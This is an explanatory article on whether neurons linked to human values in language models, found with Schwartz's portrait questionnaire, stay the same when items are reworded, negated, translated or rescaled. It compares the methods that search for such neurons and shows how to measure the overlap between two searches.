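# Do value neurons stay the same when a questionnaire is reworded?

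## Value questionnaires, neurons and the question of rewording

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Researchers now give these models the questionnaires that psychologists give to people. Some researchers have traced the models' answers, such as high ratings for wealth or loyalty, to small sets of neurons, the simple computing units inside a model, and call them "value neurons". But any search for these neurons has to use particular sentences, in one language and with one form of answer, so the neurons it finds might be tied to those choices rather than to the value itself.

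### Schwartz's values and the portrait questionnaire

Much of this work takes its idea of a value from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His chapter *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023), which dates back to 2003 and the start of the European Social Survey, defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. Obedience is a value under this definition because it can matter at work, at school and at home, but a wish to fight rising prices is not, because it depends on the state of the economy.

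Schwartz distinguishes ten values and sorts them into four higher-order groups.

| Value | Central goal | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success through shown competence | Self-enhancement |
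| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
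| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

The ten values form a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Someone who pursues achievement will often pursue power as well, and will tend to give less priority to benevolence. Schwartz reports this layout in samples from 67 countries, which is a large part of why the theory appeals to people who want an existing framework of values to compare with a model.

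His first questionnaire asked people to rate abstract phrases such as "social justice" as guiding principles in their lives, and respondents with little schooling struggled with it. The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) is easier. Each item describes a person in a sentence or two, without naming the value it measures, and asks "How much like you is this person?" Respondents tick one of six boxes. Four indicate some likeness, ranging from "very much like me" to "a little like me", and the other two are "not like me" and "not like me at all". A respondent's score for a value is the average of their answers to the two or more items that measure it, usually adjusted for their tendency to give high or low ratings overall.

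People's value scores stay fairly consistent from one questionnaire to another. When Israeli students filled in both instruments, their power scores on one correlated at .60 with their power scores on the other, more strongly than with their scores for any other value. That is well below 1, but even when Israeli students took the PVQ twice, two weeks apart, their two sets of power scores correlated at .84. Any search for value neurons needs a similar allowance, because the neurons found with two different wordings can't be expected to match more closely than those found in two runs with the same wording.

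### What a neuron is, and what it means to find and edit one

Practically all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers, a vector, for each token. This running vector is the residual stream. The model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer adds to the stream in two steps. Attention comes first and brings in information from other tokens, so that the vector at the end of a question can reflect a word near its beginning. The feed-forward block then works on each token's vector separately. If h is the vector before the layer, A what attention adds and F what the feed-forward block adds, then the layer's output is

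h + A + F.

The neurons sit in the feed-forward block. Write x for its input, h + A (real models also rescale it, which makes no difference here). Neuron number k has an input weight vector wₖ. It multiplies x and wₖ entry by entry, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function σ. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation aₖ. The neuron then adds its output weight vector vₖ to the stream, scaled by that number:

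aₖ = σ(wₖ · x), and F = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

A neuron consists of an input weight vector, an activation and an output weight vector. Many recent models add a second input vector that gates the activation. The input weights determine what the neuron responds to, and the output weights determine what effect its activation has. A neuron may therefore respond strongly to any text about money without pushing the answer towards "very much like me".

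Localising a behaviour means scoring every neuron by how closely its activity goes with that behaviour and keeping the top scorers. Editing a neuron means overwriting its activation while the model runs. If the activation is 2, the neuron adds 2v to the stream. Doubling the activation makes the neuron add 4v, and setting it to zero makes it add nothing.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, compared neurons' activity when a model answered in the spirit of a value and in the spirit of its opposite, and kept the neurons that differed. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 14,336 neurons per layer, fewer than 0.4 per cent qualified. When they amplified the neurons associated with the value and suppressed those associated with its opposite, the answers scored higher for that value when graded by a second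 language model. Editing randomly chosen neurons made no substantial difference.

Su and colleagues conclude that the neurons have a causal relationship to the model's values. The comparison with random neurons supports a causal effect on what the model writes. It is weaker evidence that the neurons belong to the value, because none of the main experiments repeats the search with a second wording to see whether it finds the same neurons. The edits also shifted answers to a 40-item PVQ whose items were not used in the search, which is some further evidence for this. But an edit can carry over to new questions even if a fresh search on those questions would pick different neurons. This would happen if many neurons had the same effect and each search found only some of them.

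### One item in five versions

One of the two PVQ items for power begins "It is important to him to be rich." Su and colleagues quote it as the kind of item that language models answer superficially, and they search for neurons with longer, open-ended questions instead. The item's simplicity is useful here because readers can see exactly how each rewording changes it.

| Version | First sentence | Second sentence | Answers on offer | Reply from someone who longs to be rich |
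|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | It is important to him to be rich. | Adds that he wants a lot of money and expensive things | Six grades | Very much like me |
| Rewording | It is important to this person to be wealthy. | None | Six grades | Very much like me |
| Negated form | It is not important to him to be rich. | He does not want a lot of money or expensive things. | Six grades | Not like me at all |
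| Translation (a plain German rendering) | Es ist ihm wichtig, reich zu sein. | Er möchte viel Geld und teure Dinge haben. | Six grades, in German | The German for "very much like me" |
| Yes/no scale | As in the original | As in the original | Yes or no | Yes |

The European Social Survey used the two-sentence items for eleven rounds, then replaced them all with reworded versions. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) lists the new items, which are all gender-neutral and nearly all a single sentence. The item about being rich keeps that goal but no longer mentions a man, money or expensive things. The scale still has six grades.

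This probably matters little for people. In a pilot for the original scale, survey methodologists split three items into the sentence about importance and the sentence about wants or likes. After correction for measurement error, answers to the two halves correlated at between .85 and .95. A strict statistical test still rejected the hypothesis that the halves measure exactly the same thing, and Sommer and colleagues warn that old and new scores are not directly comparable. They expect the order of importance among values to hold, but as of November 2025 they had no data to test this. Even a single word can affect answers. Nearly everyone identified with the milder portraits, so Schwartz added "very" to four of his proposed items, which spread the answers out.

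So the official rewording changes the amount of content in the item as well as its phrasing. A purer test of phrasing would add a version such as "Being rich matters to him. He would like plenty of money and costly possessions", which keeps the content of both sentences but replaces most of the vocabulary.

The negated form, by contrast, keeps almost every word but reverses the meaning, so it helps distinguish neurons that respond to the topic of money from neurons that favour being rich. But a person who despises wealth and a person who never thinks about it could both recognise themselves in the negated portrait, so it isn't an exact opposite of the original. The survey also provides no human benchmark for it, as none of the 21 portraits denies that a goal matters. And someone who longs to be rich has to reject a denial, which is more awkward than agreeing with a plain statement.

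Translation changes nearly every token but should keep the meaning. The survey's rules strictly require translators to stay close to the original sentence. In *Questionnaire design of the revised Human Values Scale for cross-cultural surveys*, Hanson, Sommer and colleagues (2025) tell translators to translate "wealthy" as it stands and to avoid the word "power", even though the item measures power. But languages divide up vocabulary differently. French would most naturally use "riche" for both "rich" and "wealthy", so part of the English rewording disappears in French.

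The yes/no version keeps the portrait and changes only the form of the answer. Four of the six original grades admit some likeness and two deny it, but someone who would have chosen "a little like me" could answer either yes or no. With a language model, the form of the answer also matters because the answer is a token, and a neuron that promotes one answer token does not necessarily affect another. For example, the original survey form codes "very much like me" as 1, while Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) coded it as 6 in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, where they gave a 57-item version of the PVQ to six language models. A neuron that only pushes the model towards printing "6" would look like a neuron for not wanting riches under the original coding and like one for wanting them under the 2025 coding.

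All five versions share another limitation. Schwartz defines power as control over both people and resources, but the item about being rich covers only resources. A later refinement of the theory divides the ten values into 19 and separates wealth from dominance. If a search uses only this item and finds the same neurons in every version, they may be neurons for wealth rather than for power in general. The case for calling them power neurons would be stronger if the item about being in charge also led to them.

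### The question, and three explanations of a negative answer

If a researcher runs the search on the original item and then on each of the other versions, with the same model and settings, are the top neurons the same each time?

If they don't, there are three explanations to consider:

- **A noisy method:** the search is so unreliable that it would return different neurons even if one repeated it with the same wording.
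- **Wording-specific machinery:** the model dependably uses one set of neurons to answer one version and another set to answer another.
- **No stable value representation:** nothing inside the model stands for how much wealth matters across the different versions, and each answer depends on the particular sentence and scale.

Each of these explanations would produce a poor match between two lists of neurons. Models' questionnaire answers can also shift with wording, but that does not settle which explanation applies. The remedies differ. If the cause is noise, more data or a better scoring rule may be enough. If the model uses different neurons for different wordings, the search needs to cover many wordings at once. If the model has no stable representation of the value, no search will find neurons for it.

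Whether value neurons stay the same under rewording matters to anyone who wants to use them to edit or monitor a model. A developer who wants a model to care less about money might use the PVQ item to find neurons and suppress them, lowering the model's score on the questionnaire. A user might then ask, in German and without a rating scale, whether to leave a job she loves for a better-paid one. The edit should affect the advice if the neurons represent the value, but it may not if they respond only to the sentence about the man who wants expensive things. In that case, the developer could wrongly conclude from the lower score that the edit had worked. An auditor who monitors the same neurons for signs of the value could miss it because they stay inactive when a question is phrased differently from the questionnaire.

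## How value neurons are found, and from which wordings

Two recent methods for finding value neurons use text in very different ways. ValueLocate, by Su and colleagues, selects neurons by their activity. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents NeVA, which uses text only to find a value direction, a vector inside the model that separates text expressing a value from text that does not. NeVA then picks the neurons whose output weights line up with that vector, regardless of their activity.

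### ValueLocate: neurons that are active more often

Each ValueLocate prompt combines a description of a person with a question about an everyday dilemma. For self-enhancement, the group of values that includes wealth, one description might portray someone who judges a career by its pay, and the opposite description might portray someone who is happy with little. The model is instructed to forget who it is, take on the described outlook and tone, and answer in under 300 words.

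OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and questions in the ValueInsight dataset. For each of Schwartz's four higher-order groups, Su and colleagues asked for 80 descriptions of a person with the value and 80 of a person with its opposite, 640 in total. Each description had to address the reader as "you", be at least 50 words long, and avoid naming the value or its keywords. Each of the 15,000 questions had to be at least 100 words long.

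For each neuron k, the method adds up the activations over all T tokens of a prompt:

Mₖ = aₖ(1) + aₖ(2) + … + aₖ(T)

If Mₖ is above zero, the neuron counts as active on that prompt. The method then works out pₖ⁺, the share of prompts with the value on which the neuron is active, and pₖ⁻, the same share for the opposite value. The neuron's score is the difference:

δₖ = pₖ⁺ − pₖ⁻

A neuron that is active on 55 per cent of the prompts with the value and 51 per cent of those with its opposite scores 4 percentage points. The cut-off is 3 points, so this neuron counts as a value neuron. Neurons that score below −3 points belong to the opposite set.

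Both the sum and the cut-off matter for rewording. The sum runs over the prompt's own tokens, so the words of the description directly affect the score. In Llama models, σ turns negative inputs into very small negative numbers but lets large positive ones through, so a strong reaction to a few words can determine whether a neuron counts as active on the whole prompt. Su and colleagues chose a cut-off of 3 points because the edited model's text quality levelled off there while its value scores stayed fairly high. That is a sensible way to choose neurons for editing, but it doesn't ensure that a second search would choose the same ones, and some gaps of 3 points may be sampling error.

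The search selects under 0.4 per cent of neurons, or at most 57 per layer in Llama-3.1-8B. For each of the four groups, most of these neurons are near layer 15 of 32.

The contrast between opposite poles comes from earlier work on personality. In *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons behind the "Big Five" personality traits by having a model answer questions as, say, an extrovert and then as an introvert. They found, for example, that neuron 12,975 in layer 15 of Llama-3-8B mostly had positive values when the model wrote as an agreeable person and negative values when it wrote as a disagreeable one.

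But Deng and colleagues counted activity token by token in the model's answers and required a difference of 10 points, whereas ValueLocate counts whole prompts. Their stricter cut-off still selected about 20,000 neurons, over 4 per cent of the model's total, concentrated in the deeper layers. Traits and values may well differ inside a model, but a tenfold gap in the share of neurons selected from two nearly identical architectures suggests that the counting rule strongly affects which neurons a search returns, even before the wording changes.

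### NeVA: neurons that write in the right direction

NeVA starts from 100 pairs of short texts for each of Schwartz's ten values, taken from an earlier public dataset. The two texts in a pair share a scene but differ in the value. In one text of a pair, a school principal introduces an anti-bullying programme to keep pupils safe. In the other, she decides against it because pupils should learn to handle conflicts themselves.

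Yang and colleagues feed each text to the model and take the residual stream h at the last token of a given layer. They then train a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates the probability that the text expresses the value:

P(h) = S(d · h + b)

Here S is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, b is a constant, and d, the value direction, is a vector that training adjusts until the probe separates the two kinds of text. Training uses 70 per cent of the pairs, and the method keeps a layer's probe only if it classifies more than 95 per cent of the remaining texts correctly.

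Every neuron in the layer then gets a score that compares its output weight vector vₖ with the value direction:

sₖ = cos(vₖ, d) = (vₖ · d) / (|vₖ| |d|)

A score of 1 means that the neuron writes exactly in the value direction, −1 that it writes in the opposite direction, and 0 that its output has no component along the value direction. NeVA keeps the 3 per cent of neurons with the largest absolute scores and sorts them by sign into those that support the value and those that oppose it. In Llama-3-8B, this is about 430 neurons per layer. The researchers edited layers 11 to 26, so each value has up to about 6,900 neurons.

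ValueLocate's fixed cut-off can return many neurons or none, whereas NeVA's quota always returns 430 per layer, even for a meaningless direction. The accuracy requirement guards against meaningless directions, so the evidence for NeVA's neurons depends heavily on the probe.

### How rewording enters each search

Rewording changes the input x of every neuron at nearly every token, so it can change every activation that ValueLocate counts. A neuron that responds to words about luxury could pass the cut-off when the descriptions mention expensive cars but fail when they mention a large salary, even though both portray someone who wants to be rich.

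ValueInsight partly guards against selecting neurons that respond only to a particular phrase. GPT-4o wrote its descriptions by rephrasing the same keywords, and each score averages over 80 of these wordings, so a neuron tied to a single phrase should not be selected. But all 80 came from the same generator, with the same instructions and an example to imitate, and all are in English and the second person. A neuron could depend on any of these shared features and still be selected. The portrait "It is important to him to be rich" differs from all the descriptions in length, person and directness, which is a bigger change than the variation among them.

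The choice of opposite also affects which neurons are found. Describing someone who judges a career by its pay takes different vocabulary from describing someone who is happy with little, and a neuron for the topic of money would be more active for the first description. Using the negated portrait as the opposite would reduce this problem, but the comparison would then pick out neurons that respond to the word "not".

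With NeVA, training has already fixed the output weights, and rewording the texts can't alter them. The wording matters only through the value direction. If d(A) and d(B) are the directions from two wordings, each scaled to length 1, and v̂ₖ is the neuron's output vector scaled in the same way, its score changes by

sₖ(B) − sₖ(A) = v̂ₖ · (d(B) − d(A)).

If both wordings give the same direction, NeVA returns the same neurons, even if entirely different neurons were active for each wording. NeVA doesn't measure which neurons are active, so it can even select one that is inactive on every text in the dataset.

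So a high overlap between two searches would mean different things for the two methods. With ValueLocate, it would show that the same neurons respond to both wordings, although they might have little effect on the answer. With NeVA, it would show that the two wordings lead to a similar direction, but not whether the same neurons carry the value each time.

A low overlap in NeVA would be just as hard to interpret, because small changes in the direction can change the ranking a lot. The residual stream of Llama-3-8B has 4,096 dimensions, and in so large a space most pairs of vectors are almost perpendicular, so many neurons score close to the cut-off. If the output vectors were scattered at random and the directions from two wordings were 26 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.9), the two lists would share only a little over half of their neurons. This is only a rough guide, because real output vectors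 aren't random.

The direction may also vary for reasons unrelated to wording. Seventy pairs contain 140 texts, and in 4,096 dimensions many different vectors can separate 140 texts perfectly. High accuracy on the held-out pairs shows that the chosen vector captures something general, but other vectors might have done equally well. Training a probe on 70 other pairs in the same style could produce a somewhat different direction.

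Vocabulary may shape at least some of these directions. Yang and colleagues checked which tokens each direction promotes in the model's output. The security direction promotes tokens such as "safeguard" and "crime", and the achievement direction promotes "perseverance" and "congratulations", which fit those values. But most of the top ten tokens for universalism are forms of the word "universal", and only one, "compassion", is close to what Schwartz means by it. The direction might still capture the value, since the list covers only ten tokens.

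### ValueExploration: one value against eleven others

Some searches don't use an opposite pole. *Following the Whispers of Values* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a method named ValueExploration to study twelve Chinese social values, including patriotism, equality and dedication. The prompts are dilemmas in English and Chinese, written by GPT-4o-mini. Each contains a first-person story, one choice that upholds the value, one that violates it, and a rationale for why upholding it is right. Each value has 6,000 examples.

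The model reads the whole text, and the method measures how often each neuron is active on the tokens belonging to each value. It rescales the twelve frequencies so that they add up to 1, calls them q₁ to q₁₂, and computes their entropy:

H = −(q₁ log q₁ + q₂ log q₂ + … + q₁₂ log q₁₂)

Entropy is highest when a neuron is equally active for all twelve values and zero when it is active for only one. The method keeps the 1.5 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy for English text and the lowest 2 per cent for Chinese.

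This rule finds neurons that are specific to one value's texts, but those neurons don't necessarily favour the value. The upholding and the violating choice appear in the same prompt, so a neuron that responds to any talk of the nation would score well for patriotism, whichever choice it favours. The rationale tilts the text towards the value, but the formula doesn't compare support with opposition. The rule therefore seems more likely than ValueLocate to select topic neurons.

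### What the editing experiments show

All these studies check their neurons by editing them. Su and colleagues edited between 10 and 50 neurons at a time, and the value scores rose as they edited more value neurons but not as they edited more random ones. In a similar control, Yang and colleagues found that editing random neurons changed the model little.

NeVA's edit multiplies a neuron's activation by 1.9 if its current output pushes towards the value, and by 0.1 if it pushes away. On Llama-3-8B, the edit raised the share of answers that a second language model judged to favour achievement from 6 to 52 per cent, and 98 per cent of answers were still fluent. The search for neurons had used short statements about people's actions, but the edit also worked on questions that asked for advice on dilemmas, such as whether someone should aim for partnership at her firm or change career.

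Yang and colleagues also report how much each edit affected the other values, which helps show whether the selected neurons are specific to one value. The comparison with random neurons can't show this. Editing the achievement neurons raised the power score 1.24 times as much as editing the power neurons did, so a test based only on power scores would mistake the achievement neurons for the better set of power neurons. Editing the universalism neurons raised the benevolence score 1.4 times as much as editing the benevolence neurons did. The values in each pair are neighbours in Schwartz's circle, so some spillover is expected, and NeVA has less of it on average than the steering method it was compared with.

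### The PVQ as a transfer test

ValueLocate's results on other questionnaires come closest to a test of rewording. Su and colleagues tested their neuron edits on the 40-item PVQ and on ValueBench, a collection of items from 44 psychological questionnaires. This tests transfer, because they found the neurons with one kind of text and measured the effect of editing them on another.

The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. In each cell, the first number is the score after an edit in favour of the value and the second is the score after an edit against it. A language model judge gave the scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

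| Higher-order group | ValueInsight questions | 40-item PVQ | ValueBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 4.68 / 2.21 | 4.55 / 2.23 | 4.62 / 2.28 |
| Self-transcendence | 4.60 / 2.30 | 4.48 / 2.38 | 4.54 / 2.32 |
| Conservation | 4.15 / 1.86 | 4.02 / 1.91 | 4.08 / 1.90 |
| Self-enhancement | 4.08 / 1.20 | 3.95 / 1.23 | 4.02 / 1.28 |

The effect is almost as large on the PVQ as on the ValueInsight questions. For openness to change, the gap between the two edits is 2.32 points on the PVQ and 2.47 on the ValueInsight questions. This is evidence against the idea that the neurons only affect answers to long dilemmas written by GPT-4o.

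The transfer result doesn't show that a search on PVQ items would find the same neurons. CGVST, one of the study's comparison methods, was designed to find neurons for particular tasks and selects them by a different rule, based on gradients at special tokens. Editing its neurons also changed the PVQ scores, with a gap between the two edits that was 75 to 89 per cent as large as ValueLocate's, depending on the group. Su and colleagues don't report how much the two sets of neurons overlap. A large overlap would be good evidence of a stable set, but a small one would mean that quite different sets can pass the same transfer test.

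The tables also leave out the unedited model's scores, so readers can't tell how much each edit contributed to the gap. And because the PVQ results are the judge's marks, they don't show whether an edited model would choose a different one of the six grades.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, did measure ratings. They studied five moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that splits the residual stream into many components, called features, only a few of which are active at once. As in NeVA, they ranked components by their cosine with a direction built from about 200 short scenarios per concern. Steering with the top ten features shifted the model's ratings on a moral questionnaire, and in 17 of 20 cases the shift was larger than with the full direction. They also report that steering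 moved answers to the 21-item PVQ as moral psychology would predict.

Yu and colleagues also tested the directions on new wording, using Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In all seven base models, each of the five directions separated posts about its concern from the rest, though sometimes only weakly. They report only that the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, exceeded 0.55 in every case. So directions built from tidy scenarios carry over to everyday language to some degree. But they didn't build new directions from the posts and check whether these led to the same features.

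### Has anyone repeated the search?

None of the five studies described here reports, in its main experiments, a direct test of whether rewording a questionnaire changes which neurons are found. Such a test would search for the same value or trait again with reworded items and measure the overlap between the two sets of neurons. A keyword search of the preprint server arXiv also found no such test on human values. That search was narrow and did not separately cover moral or personality neurons, so it may have missed a test described in other terms.

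*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "value neurons" in the reinforcement learning sense, where value means the reward a system can expect from its current state. It compares the neurons found with three sets of test problems and reports that they overlap more than random selections would, especially when only the highest-ranked neurons are counted. This is the right kind of comparison, but estimating whether a maths solution will succeed is very different from caring about wealth. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) does study human values, but it compares neurons found with and without an instruction to express a value, which changes the model's task rather than the wording of an item.

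Hu and colleagues came close several times to the missing test of whether rewording changes which neurons are found. They ran their search separately on English and Chinese text, but the overlaps they report are between different values within one language, such as justice and the rule of law. They also searched for neurons while the model read a complete text and while it wrote its own answer, but compared the two sets only by their effects. Deactivating the neurons found during reading lowered the model's support for the value more.

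In their most relevant experiment, Hu and colleagues replaced the search texts for two values. They used 6,000 questions from a benchmark on social bias for equality, and 4,000 items from two safety benchmarks for the rule of law. Deactivating the neurons found with these texts had a much smaller effect on the model's support for the two values than deactivating those found with the original texts. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that their own dataset is better. The difference may also arise because they measured the effect on dilemmas in the style of that dataset, which would favour neurons found with similar text. The replacement texts differ in content as well as phrasing, so this isn't a clean test of rewording. But the result suggests that the choice of text can change which neurons the search finds, since the same neurons would have had the same effect.

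## How to measure whether two searches found the same neurons

Hu and colleagues compared the neurons from different texts only by the effect of switching them off. A more direct comparison counts the neurons that the sets share. The usual measure is the Jaccard overlap:

J = (units in both sets) / (units in at least one set)

The Jaccard overlap, J, is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Suppose a search with the original portrait of the man who wants to be rich and a search with a reworded one each return 1,800 neurons, and 900 of them match. The two lists contain 2,700 different neurons in total, so J is 900 / 2,700, or 0.33. Half of each list matches the other, so J tends to make agreement look worse than it is. J also depends on the sizes of the lists. If one method returns 1,800 neurons and another returns 6,900, J can't exceed about 0.26, even if the longer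 list contains every neuron on the shorter one.

Whether an overlap of 0.33 is high or low depends on two reference values. The first is the chance level, the overlap expected between random sets of the same sizes. The second is the same-wording ceiling, the overlap between two searches that use the same wording on different halves of the data.

### Illustration 1: two random sets

Assume that two searches each pick 1,800 neurons at random from a model with 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in all. These are the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, and 1,800 is close to the most that ValueLocate could have selected in it. Each neuron in the first set has a chance of 1,800 in 458,752 of being in the second, so the expected number in both is

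1,800 × 1,800 / 458,752 ≈ 7.

J is then 7 / 3,593, or about 0.002. An overlap of 0.33 would be more than 150 times the chance level.

But real searches don't pick evenly from all layers. ValueLocate's neurons, for example, lie mostly near layer 15. If both sets of 1,800 came from the same four layers, the pool would shrink to 57,344 neurons, two random sets would share about 56, and J would rise to 0.016, eight times the earlier figure. Two searches could reach that level just by picking from the same layers. A fair estimate of chance overlap therefore uses random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer as the real sets.

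### Illustration 2: a perfectly stable set

Now assume that the model has a fixed set of M neurons for wealth. Each run of the search detects each of them with probability q, independently of the other run, and never selects a wrong neuron. On average a run finds qM neurons, both runs find q²M of the same ones, and together they find 2qM − q²M. So

J = q²M / (2qM − q²M) = q / (2 − q).

If q is 0.7, J is 0.54, so nearly half of the neurons on the combined list appear in only one run, although nothing in the model has changed. If q is 0.5, J is 0.33, so the overlap in the opening example could come from a stable set and a mediocre search.

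One wording may also give noisier results than another. Under the same assumptions, the expected overlap between two wordings is the harmonic mean of their ceilings. If the original portrait has a ceiling of 0.82 and its German translation has one of 0.33, the expected overlap is 0.47 even if both wordings involve exactly the same neurons. A researcher who measured only the English ceiling would see a drop from 0.82 to 0.47 and wrongly conclude that the translation had changed the neurons.

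To measure the ceilings, the researcher splits the data for each wording in half, runs the search on every half, and compares the results within and between wordings. Every search then uses the same amount of data, which matters because results from smaller samples usually agree less.

### Illustration 3: noise at the cut-off

ValueLocate's cut-off is a 3-point difference in how often a neuron is active for the two poles. Assume 3,750 independent prompts for each pole, which is a quarter of the 15,000 ValueInsight questions, and a neuron that is active on about half of them. The standard error of the difference, a measure of its typical sampling error, is

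√(0.5 × 0.5 / 3,750 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 3,750) ≈ 0.012,

or 1.2 points. A neuron with no real preference would then pass the cut-off in about one run in 200. That sounds rare, but if all 458,752 neurons were like this, more than 2,000 would pass by luck alone. This is more than ValueLocate selected in total, so the assumptions must be too pessimistic for most of the model. Nor can the neurons it selected all be noise, since editing them had far more effect than editing random ones. But some of them could be.

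Noise also makes a search miss real value neurons. A neuron that is truly active on 55 per cent of prompts with the value and 51 per cent of prompts with its opposite would fall below the 3-point cut-off in about one run in five. A neuron with a true gap of exactly 3 points would fall below it in half of all runs, however large the sample.

For a neuron that is active on only 5 per cent of prompts, the standard error falls to 0.5 points. Such a neuron will almost never pass the cut-off by chance, but it also needs a much larger relative change to pass, such as a rise from 3.5 to 6.5 per cent. A fixed cut-off is therefore easiest to pass for the neurons the method measures least precisely.

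Pairing the prompts, so that the model answers the same questions under both descriptions, partly cancels out differences between the questions. If a neuron's activity on the two versions has a correlation of 0.8, the standard error at half activity drops from 1.2 to 0.5 points, and the neuron with the 4-point gap passes about 97 per cent of the time.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the prompts are independent. ValueInsight has only 80 descriptions per pole, so 3,750 prompts would use each one about 47 times. If the description alone determined whether a neuron was active, the effective sample would be 80 and the standard error nearly 8 points. When the data is split in half to estimate a same-wording ceiling, the halves should therefore share no descriptions or questions. Otherwise, shared quirks of phrasing will make the ceiling too high.

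### Illustration 4: similar directions, different neurons

NeVA's lists depend on a value direction rather than on activity. Two wordings give two directions, and each direction gives every neuron a score. If the two sets of scores are jointly normal (they follow a two-dimensional bell curve) and each search keeps the top 1 per cent of neurons, the overlap depends only on the correlation between the two sets.

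| Correlation between scores | Share of each list that is also on the other | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 54% | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 85% | 0.74 |

When the correlation across all the model's neurons is 0.9, the two wordings rank them in much the same way, but the lists of top neurons still differ on almost half of their entries. Researchers can avoid misreading this by reporting both the correlation and the overlap between the lists.

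### Low overlap, far above chance

Blicharz and Grunwald measured both a chance level and something close to a ceiling for overlap, though for a different problem, in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026). They searched BERT, an older Google model that reads text but isn't built to write it, for units that distinguish AI-written from human text. They ran a separate search for each of six text generators, including GPT-4 and GPT-2. Their "neurons" are entries of the residual stream at a marker token that opens each text. These aren't feed-forward neurons, but overlap is calculated the same way. BERT has 12 layers with 768 entries each, which gives 9,216 candidates.

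The search trains a classifier with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, then selects the units whose weights remain nonzero. For each generator, Blicharz and Grunwald ran the search 15 times on different portions of the data and kept the 45 to 62 units that it selected in at least 12 runs.

Runs on the same generator, which set the ceiling, had an average overlap of 0.67 to 0.76. The final sets for different generators had an average overlap of 0.073, against 0.003 by chance. That is about 24 times the chance level but only a tenth of the ceiling. Both comparisons are needed to show that the sets are related but different.

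The average also hides differences between pairs of generators. The sets for Cohere and Mistral, both further trained to follow instructions, had an overlap of 0.244, or 21 shared units. GPT-4's set shared no units with the set for GPT-2, which had no such training. An average over many rewordings of a questionnaire could similarly hide two families of wordings that each have their own neurons.

The random sets came from all 12 layers, but the sets for instruction-trained generators have 30 to 36 per cent of their units in the last layer, so the chance level was too low for them. Matching the random sets to these by layer (with the first ten layers treated as one block) nearly doubles the chance level for Cohere and Mistral. Their overlap falls from 86 to about 48 times chance, which is still a large overlap. The ceiling is probably too high, because any two runs on a generator shared about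 three-quarters or more of their training texts, and runs on independent halves would have agreed less.

Blicharz and Grunwald also tried a second selection rule, which scores each unit on its own, on the same data. They conclude that the two rules select largely different units, because the Jaccard overlap (J) between the resulting sets was only 0.05 to 0.19. That is true for GPT-2, where each rule selected about 85 units and roughly 15 were in both sets. For GPT-4, however, the first rule selected 74 units and the second selected 491, so J couldn't exceed 0.15. The reported J of 0.127 implies that about 64 of the 74 units were also in the larger set. When set sizes differ this much, the share of the smaller set that is also in the larger one is more informative than J.

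### Same neurons or same job?

Comparing the lists of neurons from two searches can show whether the searches found the same neurons, but not whether those neurons do the same thing. That requires a transfer test, in which a researcher edits the neurons found under one wording and measures the effect on answers to another wording.

The effect also needs reference points. Suppose that editing the neurons found with the original portrait moves answers to the reworded one by 1.0 grade on average. Editing the neurons found with the reworded portrait moves those answers by 1.2, and editing random neurons from the same layers moves them by 0.1. The transfer is then (1.0 − 0.1) / (1.2 − 0.1), or about 82 per cent. Su and colleagues had no neurons found with PVQ items to compare theirs with, so this percentage is unknown for value neurons.

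Blicharz and Grunwald ran a related test without edits. They selected units using four of five families of generators, trained a classifier on those units alone and tested it on the fifth family. The classifier used at most 1.4 per cent of the units but reached 86 to 94 per cent of the accuracy of one that used them all. Guessing would get half the answers right if human and AI texts are equally common, and counting only accuracy above 50 per cent lowers the range to about 68 to 88 per cent. The test also didn't include a comparison with random units, so part of the success may come from how widely the information is spread across BERT.

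Edits to the selected units suggest that information about whether a text is AI-written is spread very widely across the model. A classifier used all 9,216 units to tell AI-written text from human text. Copying the selected units' values from an AI-written text into a human one changed the classifier's verdict 10 to 16 times as often as copying random units' values did. But replacing the selected units' values with their averages lowered its accuracy by no more than 0.11 percentage points for five of the six generators, because the remaining units carried enough of the same information to make up for the loss.

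This kind of back-up can make two searches find different neurons even though both are right. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes it for factual recall, such as completing "The capital of Tanzania is". In the paper's example, a search finds ten neurons for a fact. Suppressing only neurons 1 and 2, or only neurons 3, 4 and 5, barely affects the probability of the right answer. Suppressing all five makes the probability collapse, because the model needs at least one of the two groups.

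Chen and colleagues call such neurons "degenerate", a term from biology for different structures that can perform the same function. They distinguish this from plain redundancy because each group may also have other functions. For example, deleting neurons 1 and 2 could leave this fact intact but damage another.

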